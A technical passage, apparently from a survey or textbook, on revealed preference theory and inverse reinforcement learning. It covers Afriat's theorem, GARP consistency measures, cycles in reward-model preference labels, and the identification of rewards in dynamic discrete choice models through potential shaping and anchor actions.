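Here xₜ is the basket bought on trip t, pₜ is the list of prices on that trip, and pₜ·xₛ is what basket xₛ would have cost at those prices. Uₜ is the utility assigned to xₜ. The multiplier λₜ must be positive and can be read as the value of an extra pound on trip t. If xₛ would have cost 5 pounds more than xₜ, the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most 5λₜ. If xₛ would have cost 5 pounds less, its utility must be lower by at least 5λₜ, or the shopper would have saved the money.

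For (6, 2) and (3, 3) there are two inequalities. At the earlier prices (3, 3) was 1 pound cheaper than (6, 2), so U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁. At the later prices (6, 2) was 5 pounds dearer than (3, 3), so U₁ ≤ U₂ + 5λ₂. Together they say that

λ₁ ≤ U₁ − U₂ ≤ 5λ₂

Many numbers satisfy this, and each solution gives a utility function for all baskets, including those the shopper never bought:

U(x) = the smallest, over all trips t, of Uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)

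Setting both multipliers to 1, U₂ to 0 and U₁ to 1 gives the smaller of r + 2l − 9 and 2r + l − 9, where r is kilos of rice and l is kilos of lentils. Raising U₁ to 5 gives the smaller of r + 2l − 5 and 2r + l − 9. Both functions fit both trips, but they rank some bundles differently. The first ranks (1, 8) above (9, 0), and the second ranks it below. If both foods cost £1 a kilo and the shopper has £9 to spend, the first function predicts a purchase of (4.5, 4.5) and the second predicts (6.5, 2.5). So the two trips leave open part of the ranking as well as the size of the utility differences.

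No utility function of this kind fits some other purchases. Suppose the shopper buys (2, 4) when rice costs 1 and lentils cost 2, and (4, 2) when the prices are reversed. Each time, the shopper buys more of the more expensive food and spends 10 pounds when the other basket would have cost 8. The inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive multipliers.

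### Properties that purchases cannot test

By Afriat's theorem, any finite set of purchases that fits a locally non-satiated preference also fits a concave and strictly increasing utility function. An economist who assumes concavity and monotonicity will therefore never see the data contradict them, but this lack of contradiction isn't evidence that the shopper's preferences have these properties.

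When budget lines are straight, concavity has no testable consequences beyond GARP. Someone with utility r² + l² dislikes mixtures and always spends the whole budget on whichever food is cheaper. Someone with utility r + l doesn't care about mixing and can make the same purchases, so choices from straight budget lines can't distinguish the two. A direct choice between (5, 5) and (9, 0) would distinguish them. The first person would take (9, 0), for a utility of 81 rather than 50, and the second would take (5, 5), for a utility of 10 rather than 9. This identification limit therefore comes from the shape of budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues note that concavity does have testable consequences beyond GARP when prices are not linear, as with some quantity discounts.

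Monotonicity is similar. A shopper who hates lentils and has utility r − l never buys any. But a function such as r + 0.01l also predicts no lentils, as long as lentils always cost more than a hundredth as much as rice. A small enough positive weight will fit the data however cheap lentils were on the cheapest trip. The difference matters when someone uses the fitted function to predict whether this shopper would welcome a free sack of lentils.

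These results make concavity a convenient assumption for prediction algorithms. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025), for example, combines revealed preference with inverse reinforcement learning and fits consumer choices with a neural network whose output is concave in the quantities bought. The method outperformed the benchmark on synthetic data, with and without noise. With finitely many purchases at linear prices, concavity excludes no pattern of choice that GARP allows, but fitting the network still means choosing one function from the many that Afriat's theorem permits.

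### How far purchases are from consistent

GARP is an all-or-nothing test, and real shoppers often fail it. Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail, now called the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper prefers it to another basket only if that basket would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards comparisons in which the other basket cost almost as much as the chosen one. The index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (strictly, the least upper bound of such values).

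For (2, 4) and (4, 2), the index is 0.8. Each rejected basket would have cost 80 percent of the money spent, so at any higher e both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At 0.8 they become weak preferences, which are consistent if the baskets are equally good. One can therefore describe the shopper as wasting up to a fifth of the budget. A trader who knew about the inconsistency could buy (2, 4) for 8 pounds where lentils are cheap and sell it to the shopper for 10 where they are expensive, then buy (4, 2) for 8 where lentils are expensive and sell it to the shopper for 10 where they are cheap, for a total profit of 4 pounds.

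The index depends on the worst cycle, so one large violation can lower it more than many small ones. Houtman and Maks proposed instead finding the largest number of purchases that are consistent with each other. This is harder to compute, and it can exclude a purchase over a trivial discrepancy.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured how consistently 1,182 adults made choices. The adults came from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices, each time dividing points between a blue and a red account along a randomly drawn budget line. The line set how many points they gave up in one account for each point they added to the other. The computer then selected one account with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds to pay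 out, at a quarter of a euro per point.

The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's violations. Only 22.8 percent of participants had no violations, and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian has suggested. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920 and those over 64 averaged 0.843. By the Houtman–Maks measure, an average of 22.4 of the 25 choices were consistent.

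Scores like these are hard to interpret without knowing how random choices would score. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, the budget lines never cross, and even random purchases will satisfy GARP. When two lines cross, a violation is possible but unlikely. Suppose someone with £10 picks a random point on the budget line when rice costs £1 and lentils cost £2, and again when the prices are swapped. The person violates GARP only if each choice falls in the third of its line that lies inside the other budget, which happens one time in nine. Choosing from 25 lines gives 300 pairs, and so many more chances of a violation.

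Economists call a test's ability to detect random choosers its power. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random from budget lines like those in the experiment. Every one of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. Only about 5 percent scored above 0.925, a level that more than half of the real participants reached. So although most real participants failed the exact test, their consistency was not due to budget lines on which random choosers would also score well.

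A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices, however. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, because their choices maximise the number of blue points. But both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points were more expensive, this person would have given up a larger prize for a smaller one at the same odds. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's data, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733 because the recalculated index tests a narrower hypothesis, that a utility function both fits the choices and treats the two accounts alike.

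Participants who scored one standard deviation higher also came from households with 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation in a fairly small sample (517 households in the main analysis), but it would be hard to explain if participants were inconsistent only because their mouse slipped.

### Whether more purchases recover the preference

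The two trips for rice and lentils did not determine the ranking of (1, 8) and (9, 0). More trips at other prices could narrow the possibilities, and under suitable assumptions the data determine the whole ranking in the limit. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell proved an early result of this kind in 1978. *Preference Identification* (2018) explains that he took a growing list of observations of a consumer's demand and, for each finite list, any preference that rationalized it. As the list grows, these preferences converge to the one that generated the demand.

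The result depends on restrictions on how demand behaves. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, describes them as a boundary condition and an "income-Lipschitz" condition, which limits how abruptly purchases can respond to income. An example due to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley shows that, without such restrictions, even complete knowledge of demand may not identify the preference.

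Chambers, Echenique and Lambert extended the analysis to experiments in which people choose between pairs of options. Continuity and monotonicity are the important assumptions here, because they let each answer settle more than the pair asked about. If someone prefers (6, 2) to (3, 3), monotonicity implies that they also prefer (7, 3) to (2, 2), and continuity implies that they prefer baskets very near (6, 2) to baskets very near (3, 3). As the questions cover the space of baskets more densely, there is less room for two preferences to fit all the answers and still disagree. If the options were unrelated objects, an answer about one pair would give no information about pairs that share no option with it.

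The form of monotonicity needed depends on how choices are interpreted. If a choice means only that the chosen option is at least as good as the others, total indifference would explain every choice. *Recovering utility* (2023) notes that the earlier result used this weaker interpretation and assumed strictly monotone preferences, which rules out total indifference. Its own theorem assumes only weak monotonicity, but requires the options a person would choose to be exactly the best ones available. Both results also assume that a stable preference generated the data.

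The ranking converges, but the utility function remains ordinal. The disagreement about (1, 8) and (9, 0) therefore comes from limited data when these assumptions hold.

Infinite data can also rule out properties that finite data cannot, such as continuity. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Philip Reny in which a buyer facing prices of 1 and 1 takes (1, 0). At prices of 1 and 2, the buyer then makes an infinite sequence of purchases approaching (0, 1), each revealed better than all earlier ones, including (1, 0). Utility therefore rises along the sequence and stays above the utility of (1, 0). But the buyer could have afforded (0, 1) when taking (1, 0), so (0, 1) can be no better than (1, 0). Utility must drop suddenly at (0, 1), so no continuous function fits all the purchases, although every finite subset of them has one that fits.

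### Cycles in preference labels

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which are simpler than purchases. A label on two responses gives information about only those two, whereas a purchase gives information about every basket the shopper could have afforded. Comparisons also have no prices, so the multipliers in Afriat's inequalities have no counterpart.

If every label is a strict preference, some reward function fits all of them if and only if they contain no cycle. A cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A would require A's reward to exceed itself. If there is no cycle, at least one response never loses a comparison. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each response to one that beat it, and with finitely many responses this would eventually return to an earlier one. Assigning the unbeaten response the highest reward, removing it and repeating with the rest produces rewards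 that agree with every label. As with purchases, finding a fit gives no information about the spacing of the numbers.

Training a reward model doesn't include this check. It produces a model whether or not the labels are consistent, and if the labels contain a cycle, the model must disagree with at least one label in it. A low rate of disagreement between model and labels is therefore reassuring only if the comparisons could have produced a cycle. If each prompt has just two responses and one comparison, no cycle is possible, so even labels produced by coin tosses would pass. With three responses and all three comparisons, coin tosses produce a cycle in 2 of the 8 possible patterns, or 25 percent of the time. With five responses and all ten comparisons, the figure is about 88 percent. If one triple in five contains a cycle, that rate should be compared with the 25 percent expected from pure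 noise.

A fair number of labels can also be wrong even when cycles are rare. If a labeller has a true order for three responses and gets each comparison wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, then 27 percent of triples contain an error but only 9 percent contain a cycle. In the other 18 percent, the errors produce a different but consistent order.

Pooling labels from several people can create another kind of cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority labels form a cycle that no single reward function can fit. Someone who tested only the pooled labels could wrongly conclude that the labellers were confused, when testing each labeller separately would reveal no cycle.

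Restricting the reward function makes the test stricter, as the mirror-image data did for the Dutch participants. For instance, a developer may suspect that a labeller judges answers by length alone. If the labeller prefers the longer answer to one prompt and the shorter answer to another, the labels form no cycle, but a reward that always favours longer answers or always favours shorter ones cannot fit both.

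Cost efficiency has no direct equivalent for preference labels, because a label doesn't record how much the labeller gave up. The Houtman–Maks approach still applies, since one can count how many labels must be removed before the rest are free of cycles. One can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer each answer and check whether the cycles disappear when the slight preferences are removed.

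### Revealed preference as inverse reinforcement learning

Afriat's theorem also applies to machines whose behaviour an observer can influence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses it to study a radar that adapts to what it is tracking. In one example, the radar divides its time among several drones. A drone's "price" is how precisely the radar expects to know its position, which the drone's operator can change by manoeuvring. The radar's "purchase" is the share of time it gives each drone, and its budget is a limit on average precision. After enough manoeuvres, the operator can check whether the time shares satisfy GARP and, if they do, solve the Afriat inequalities for utility functions the radar might be maximising.

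Unlike Ng and Russell, who assumed the observed behaviour was optimal, Krishnamurthy first tests whether any utility function fits it, then recovers a set of functions rather than a single estimate. The observer can use this set to predict which responses to a new price would be consistent with the earlier ones. Another difference is that the observer chooses the prices, as Amin and Singh's observer chose the transition probabilities.

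Krishnamurthy argues that a single estimate of the utility function is not useful because any increasing transformation of it fits equally well. But these transformations all predict the same choices. A better reason is that functions that fit the data can rank the options differently, as they did with (1, 8) and (9, 0). The data don't determine which of these functions to choose, so users who still want a single one need an additional rule. Krishnamurthy lists several, including a maximum-margin rule similar in spirit to Ng and Russell's heuristic.

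Although the method is called "inverse reinforcement learning", it recovers only an ordinal utility function, which ranks the radar's responses within a single period, given a budget that the observer knows. Because the function is ordinal, it isn't safe to treat its values as step-by-step rewards and add them up over time.

### What a failed test shows

When data violate GARP, at least one of the assumptions behind the test is false, but the violation doesn't show which. The simplest possibility is noise, such as a shopper clicking on the wrong point or a scanner recording the wrong quantity. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, point out that measurement error can make a utility-maximising radar fail Afriat's test. They propose a statistical version that checks whether the violations are larger than the known amount of noise would produce. This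 helps when the observer can measure the noise separately, which is much harder for a person's lapses of attention than for a radio receiver.

The model of the choice may also be wrong. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example that fits a child with 3 pounds at a stall that sells only whole ice creams and cakes. On Monday an ice cream costs 3 pounds and a cake costs 2, and the child buys an ice cream. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and the child buys a cake. These purchases violate GARP, because each day the child could have bought the other day's choice for less. But a child who likes both equally and has no other use for the spare pound has made no mistake. The test assumes that money left over could have bought a little more of something, which was impossible at this stall. If the child could have spent the spare pound on sweets by weight, the same purchases would be harder to justify.

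Leaving out a circumstance that affects preferences has a similar effect. Someone who buys soup in January and ice cream in July may look inconsistent if the economist doesn't record the temperature. Choi and colleagues note that such factors can produce violations if they change between choices, but not if they stay fixed during the experiment. In reward learning, the missing factor might be the labeller's instructions, or what the labeller imagined someone would use an answer for.

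A person may also have no stable preference. They may decide by rules of thumb, or respond to how the options are presented, choosing differently between the same two options when the layout changes. Choi and colleagues observe that people may cope with a complicated problem by adopting a simple rule, and that their choices can then satisfy GARP without reflecting what they really prefer. A machine may even fail the test on purpose. Krishnamurthy considers a radar that gives up a little performance so that an observer cannot work out its utility function.

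Further data can help separate these explanations. If noise is the cause, repeating the same question should produce different answers. If the model omits something, the same cycle should recur but disappear when the analyst compares only choices made in the same circumstances. If the choices follow the layout of the screen, rearranging the screen should reverse them. It is difficult to decide which circumstances a preference may legitimately depend on. Most people would allow the temperature, but few would allow the position of a button. An analyst who allows every circumstance will never find a violation, because each choice can then have its own utility function.

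## Choices over time: dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists who study decisions over time allow for circumstances they can't see, but make assumptions about how those circumstances vary. In John Rust's 1987 study of city bus engines, which set the pattern for this work, a maintenance manager repeatedly decides whether to replace a worn engine or keep it running, trading a cost now against costs later. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that engine prices had been too stable for a simple regression to show how price affects demand. Rust instead inferred the payoffs behind the manager's decisions and used them to work out the demand for engines.

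Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. It describes the manager with a Markov decision process, as we did for the household robot, and serves the same purpose as inverse reinforcement learning.

### Two models with the same choice probabilities

In a Markov decision process there is usually one best action in each state. A model in which the best action depends only on mileage therefore can't explain why one bus gets a new engine and another with the same mileage doesn't. To allow for this, Rust split the reward for each action into two parts. The first, r(s, a), depends on the recorded state s and the action a, and the analyst can work it out. The second is a random shock that only the manager sees, which might represent a strange noise from the engine or a mechanic with a free afternoon. The shocks are drawn anew each period from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve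 that economists chose because it keeps the formulas simple.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, leaving out the current shock. Let V(s) be the average value of being in state s before the shocks are known. With shocks that average zero and have a standard spread, the model comes down to three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b), summing over all actions b

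π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here γ is the discount factor, E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that action a may lead to, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. The last equation is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit.

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent chooses action probabilities directly, with no hidden shocks, and earns a bonus at each step equal to their entropy, −Σ π log π. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. In each state, the agent chooses probabilities to maximise the average of Q plus the entropy. As the probability of action a increases, this total changes at the rate Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) − 1. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another.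 So log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) minus a constant, which is the softmax rule again, and the maximum total is log Σ exp Q(s, b).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, goes through the proof that both models produce the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution of observed behaviour when they have the same reward and discount factor. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every value of Q shifts by the same amount and the choices don't change.

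### What the randomness means

Suppose a commuter's Q is 1 for cycling to work and 0 for taking the bus. Both models predict cycling on 73 percent of days. The average Q of the chosen option is 0.73, but V is 1.31, which is 0.58 higher. In Rust's model, this difference is the benefit of choosing after seeing the day's circumstances, for example by taking the bus when it rains. In the maximum-entropy model, it is the value the commuter puts on mixing the two options.

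Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a different derivation for one-off choices, in which entropy measures how hard it is to learn about the options. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy approach for a statistical reason. Many policies match the recorded behaviour on the features an analyst has chosen, and the one with the highest entropy assumes the least beyond that match. This argument does not require people to like randomising.

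Kang points out that records of states, actions and next states can't distinguish the two models. But the difference matters in practice. Suppose an app starts booking the commuter's transport, choosing the bike at random on 73 percent of days. A commuter who simply likes variety loses nothing. A commuter who was responding to the weather now cycles in the rain, and the average value falls from 1.31 to 0.73. A record of the weather could reduce this identification limit.

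How much can be learned about rewards from the data also depends on the explanation for randomness. O'Briant contrasts preference shocks like Rust's with the "wind" in some early work on inverse reinforcement learning. In the wind model, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With five actions, it takes the best one 76 percent of the time and each of the others 6 percent of the time, regardless of how much their values differ. The frequencies therefore show which action is best but not by how much. Under preference shocks, a small advantage produces a small difference in frequency, so the frequencies contain cardinal information. That information is only as reliable as the assumption about the shocks. It also measures rewards only relative to the spread of the shocks, because doubling all the rewards and the spread together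 would leave every choice probability the same.

### One missing number per state

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule for two actions a and b in the same state gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The choice probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but they don't directly show how one state compares with another.

With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so each state supplies only A − 1 independent probabilities, or S × (A − 1) in total. That is one too few for each state, or S too few overall. With 10 states and 3 actions, for example, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent probabilities.

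Combining the equations for Q and π shows what is missing:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The data provide the probabilities and the transitions, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, and no other rewards produce it. (This assumes that the analyst knows the discount factor and that the agent knows the true transition probabilities. If the agent's beliefs are unknown too, even more rewards fit.)

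Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. The commuter would get −0.31 for cycling and −1.31 for taking the bus. A reward built this way fits any behaviour perfectly, even behaviour that involves years of planning, but it describes an agent with no reason to plan, because every state is worth the same. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a method has separated what people enjoy now from what they are working towards.

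Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a term of the form

γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, called a potential. Adding such a term is potential shaping, and it works like a loan. If one state has a potential of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent receives an extra 9 for an action that leads to that state, then pays back 10 on its next step. Nine now and ten one step later cancel out at this discount factor. An agent that stays in the state borrows 9 again each time it repays 10, so it pays a net 1 per step, like interest. Over a whole history all the loans cancel except for any repayment due in the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore leaves the comparison between policies unchanged.

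### When shaping changes the decision

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, L and R. L pays 1 and leads to state 1. R pays 0 and leads to state 2. Both states are absorbing, which means that the agent never leaves, and neither pays anything. Now add shaping with a potential of 10 on state 2 and 0 elsewhere:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action L | 1 | 1 |
| Action R | 0 | 9 |
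| Each step in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in state 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for L | 1 | 1 |
| Total for R if it leads to state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for R if it leads to state 1 | 0 | 9 |

Under the shaped reward, choosing R gives a reward of 9 immediately and −1 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the −1 rewards are worth −10 when they begin and −9 at the time of the choice, so R still totals 0. Under either reward, a perfect planner picks L and a softmax chooser picks L 73 percent of the time.

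Both columns describe realistic people. One takes a job they don't mind without a bonus, and the other takes a job that bores them for ever in return for a signing bonus of 9. They make the same choices as long as the bonus and the boredom always occur together.

Now suppose the environment changes so that R leads to state 1. Under the true reward, L is still better, by 1 to 0. Under the shaped reward, R now earns a total of 9, because the agent still gets the bonus but avoids the boredom. A system that had learned the shaped reward would therefore pick R almost every time, even though it matched the behaviour in the original environment perfectly.

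The error depends on how the learner stores the reward. A table indexed by state and action has a single entry for R, which includes the 9 that came from the potential of state 2. If the table is also indexed by next state, the 9 belongs only to the entry for "R, arriving in state 2". The entry for "R, arriving in state 1" uses the potential of state 1, which is 0, so that entry is 0 and the agent correctly picks L. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping in this form preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

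But R never led to state 1 in the original data, so the data don't determine the entry for that outcome. The entry is right only if the learner fills it in using the shaping formula, and a value of 1,000 would fit the data just as well.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, tries to build in the formula by training one network for the reward and another for the potential, then keeping only the first. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot, in which the experimenters disabled two of the legs after training. A policy from an imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. The method's guarantee applies when the reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. If rewards also depend on actions, the two networks can divide the same total in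 different ways, and the reward network could learn either column of the table.

### Perfect and noisy demonstrators

A demonstrator who never errs reveals less about rewards than one who errs in a known way. If a demonstrator always picks L over R, we learn only that L has the higher total reward. If L's total is 1, for example, R's could be 0, 0.99 or −1,000.

Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a policy that takes every optimal action with some probability. A reward fits exactly when there is a function Ψ, the value of each state, such that the immediate reward plus the discounted average of Ψ at the next state equals Ψ(s) for each optimal action in state s and is lower for every other action. Ψ can be any function of the state, and the shortfall can be any positive amount and can differ from action to action.

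A noisy demonstrator's choice probabilities determine each shortfall, so fewer reward functions fit its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove this for maximum-entropy agents and for "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which apply the softmax rule to the values an error-free planner would calculate. Either kind of behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that shift reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

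Shifts of reward between next states explain the result that a learned reward can imply any average value in a new environment, even if the learner knows the demonstrator's entire Q function. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, these shifts are impossible and only shaping remains. Shaping alone can still lead to the wrong choice, as the table shows. Letting the reward also depend on the next state protects against that error but makes the shifts possible.

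### Predictions that don't depend on the missing numbers

A counterfactual question can have a definite answer even when the reward is ambiguous, as with the robot in the locked house. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues studied when this happens in dynamic discrete choice models. In a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, they describe their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", because some important classes of counterfactual are robust while others depend on restrictions that can't be tested with the data.

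The choice between L and R shows why. Suppose the government pays a bonus of 2 to anyone who picks R. The true reward then gives R a total of 2, and so does the shaped reward, since 9 + 2 − 9 = 2. Under both rewards, a softmax chooser picks R 73 percent of the time. The two rewards also give the same prediction when any other known amount is added to the reward for an action. In Rust's setting, the analyst would also need to know how much a dollar is worth in the units of the reward.

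A percentage change to one action's reward, however, makes the true and shaped rewards predict different choice probabilities. Halving R's immediate reward leaves its true total at 0 but reduces its shaped total to 4.5 − 9 = −4.5. The predicted probability of L is still 73 percent under the true reward, but it rises above 99 percent under the shaped reward. Changing the transitions also makes the predictions differ, as it did when R led to state 1.

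*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that, with the same transitions and discount factor, data on past behaviour still identify how an agent would respond if some actions were removed. They also identify the difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of the policy can replace the true reward in these calculations. In the example, it is −0.31 for L and −1.31 for R, which correctly puts L ahead by 1.

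A streaming service could therefore use viewing records to predict the effect of dropping a programme, as long as this doesn't change how viewing today affects tastes tomorrow. The same records might not be enough to predict the effect of releasing episodes weekly instead of all at once, because weekly release changes the transitions.

The data can identify how much welfare an agent gains by switching from one policy to another, but not how well off the agent is in one state compared with another. Under the true reward, people in states 1 and 2 are equally well off, while under the shaped reward, a person in state 2 has a value of −10. People's choices therefore can't show whether those who chose R now need help.

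### Anchor actions

When several rewards fit the same behaviour, a common response is to choose one by some rule. O'Briant tested an implementation of Ng and Russell's maximum-margin approach on agents moving around a five-by-five grid. The method could assign each cell only a payoff of −1, 0 or 1. Maximising a margin pushes each payoff to the edge of its permitted range, unless a penalty for large values sets it to 0. The recovered values therefore depend more on the rule than on the agent.

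Economists usually add an assumption about the reward instead. They may assume a formula with a few unknown parameters, such as a maintenance cost that rises in proportion to mileage, which rules out shaped rewards that don't fit the formula. Or they may assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. This second assumption, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed in 2002, supplies one number per state, or S numbers in total, as many as are missing.

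The recovery takes two steps. If the anchor action in state s is a₀, then

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s)

where the average is over the states that a₀ may lead to. There is one such equation per state, and everything in them is known except V. With a discount factor below 1 they have exactly one solution. The analyst then puts V into the earlier formula and reads off all the other rewards.

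Suppose the analyst in the example assumes that R and both absorbing states have a reward of 0. The absorbing states then have a value of 0, the starting state has a value of −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the reward for L is log 0.73 + 1.31, which is 1. If the true reward is the left column of the table, this is correct. If it is the right column, the analyst still gets 1 for L and 0 for R, and the model still fits perfectly, but its prediction for an environment where R leads to state 1 is wrong. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

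*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the known quantity can be the average reward in every state under some fixed rule for choosing actions, instead of the reward for a single action. A company could estimate that average from a trial in which it assigns actions by the rule and measures the rewards directly. The anchor would then come from data other than observed choices, but only if the trial measured what people pursue in their ordinary choices.

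### Leaving as an anchor

An anchor is easier to defend when it describes something about the situation. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied people who read fiction in instalments and can continue or quit at each chapter. Lee and colleagues assume that quitting brings a reward of 0 and that nothing follows it, so its total value is also 0.

With this assumption, the value of reaching a chapter is the negative log of the share of readers who quit there. If 10 percent quit, the value is 2.30, and if 50 percent quit, it is 0.69. The reward for reading the chapter is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of reaching the next one.

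Suppose 10 percent of readers quit at chapter 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. If 50 percent quit at chapter 6, the reward for reading chapter 5 is 1.57. If only 10 percent quit at chapter 6, the reward for reading chapter 5 is 0.12. The quit rate at chapter 5 is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at that chapter would miss the difference. In the second case, readers are mostly reading chapter 5 to reach what comes next.

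Lee and colleagues included the chapters' text in the state and computed the effects of different pricing policies. They concluded that a publisher should make weaker episodes free and charge for the most engaging ones. Free access helps readers who are willing to pay get through the weak episodes, which can increase later purchases. Rawat and Rust also report a field experiment in which a model estimated on the control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original data, which a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy would also achieve.

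The assumption could still fail, because a reader who quits one serial may start another, and the alternatives may be better in some weeks than in others. If better entertainment elsewhere makes quitting worth more during the holidays, the model will underestimate how much readers enjoy the chapters released then.

### More than one environment

An analyst can observe people with the same reward in different environments instead of assuming part of the reward. If R leads to state 1 in a second environment, the two columns of the table predict opposite behaviour there, so a few observations would distinguish them.

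Observing people with different discount factors can also help distinguish the two rewards. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 gives less weight to the endless −1 in state 2. Under the shaped reward, R is worth 9 − 1 = 8 to this person, who would nearly always pick it. R is then like a signing bonus for a dull job, which most people find more tempting when they are impatient. Under the true reward, R is still worth 0, and impatience has no effect on a choice between a payment of 1 and nothing.

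Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors can be enough to identify the reward up to an additive constant. Amin and Singh's experiments with the household robot determined neither the constant nor the scale of the reward, but in Cao and colleagues' setting the spread of the shocks sets the scale.

Two environments identify the reward only if they differ in the right way. In the example, choices cannot reveal a bonus paid in the starting state for either action, because neither environment ever leads back to the start. Cao and colleagues state a general condition that excludes such cases, but it is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to check it by calculation. Each environment has its own unknown value for each of the S states, so two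 environments have 2S unknowns. The reward for each state and action must be the same in both environments, which gives S × A equations. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when 2S − 1 of these equations are independent. The same approach works for more than two environments. If the environments differ only in their discount factor, the actions must differ enough in where they lead.

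Some rewards remain unidentified however many people and environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any process with an exogenous variable, one that develops independently of the actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. A farmer's choices may show that umbrellas are worth more in the rain, but not whether the farmer likes rain, because no action makes rain more or less likely. Adding 5 to the reward for every rainy day would change none of the farmer's decisions.

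This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the farmer will do on another farm where the weather is also beyond the farmer's control, but it would matter if the farmer could make it rain. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, which guarantees only that a reward compatible with the observed behaviour leads to the best policy in a particular new environment.

All these results hold only if the people observed have the same reward. City and country drivers face different traffic, but they may also differ in how much they mind waiting. An analyst who assumed they minded it equally would mistake the effects of their different tastes for effects of the roads.

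### Choices that depend on rivals

Identifying firms' payoffs raises a further problem, because their profits depend on what other firms do. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market before it knows its rival's decision. Suppose entry earns 6 if the rival stays out and 2 if the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, entry earns 4 on average, and the firm behaves as if it earned 4 in either case. Data from markets where the rival enters only a quarter of the time would distinguish these payoffs from a constant 4, since entry there earns 5 on average.

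Liu and Lin show that changes in the rival's behaviour separate the payoffs that the firm earns with and without the rival. These changes can't remove potential shaping, because shaping leaves the firm's choices unchanged whatever the rival does. Changes in the transitions can remove shaping, but they can't separate payoffs that appear in the data only as averages.

If the payoffs can take any form, identifying them up to a constant requires at least two sets of transition probabilities. It also requires at least

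(M × B − 1) / (M − 1)

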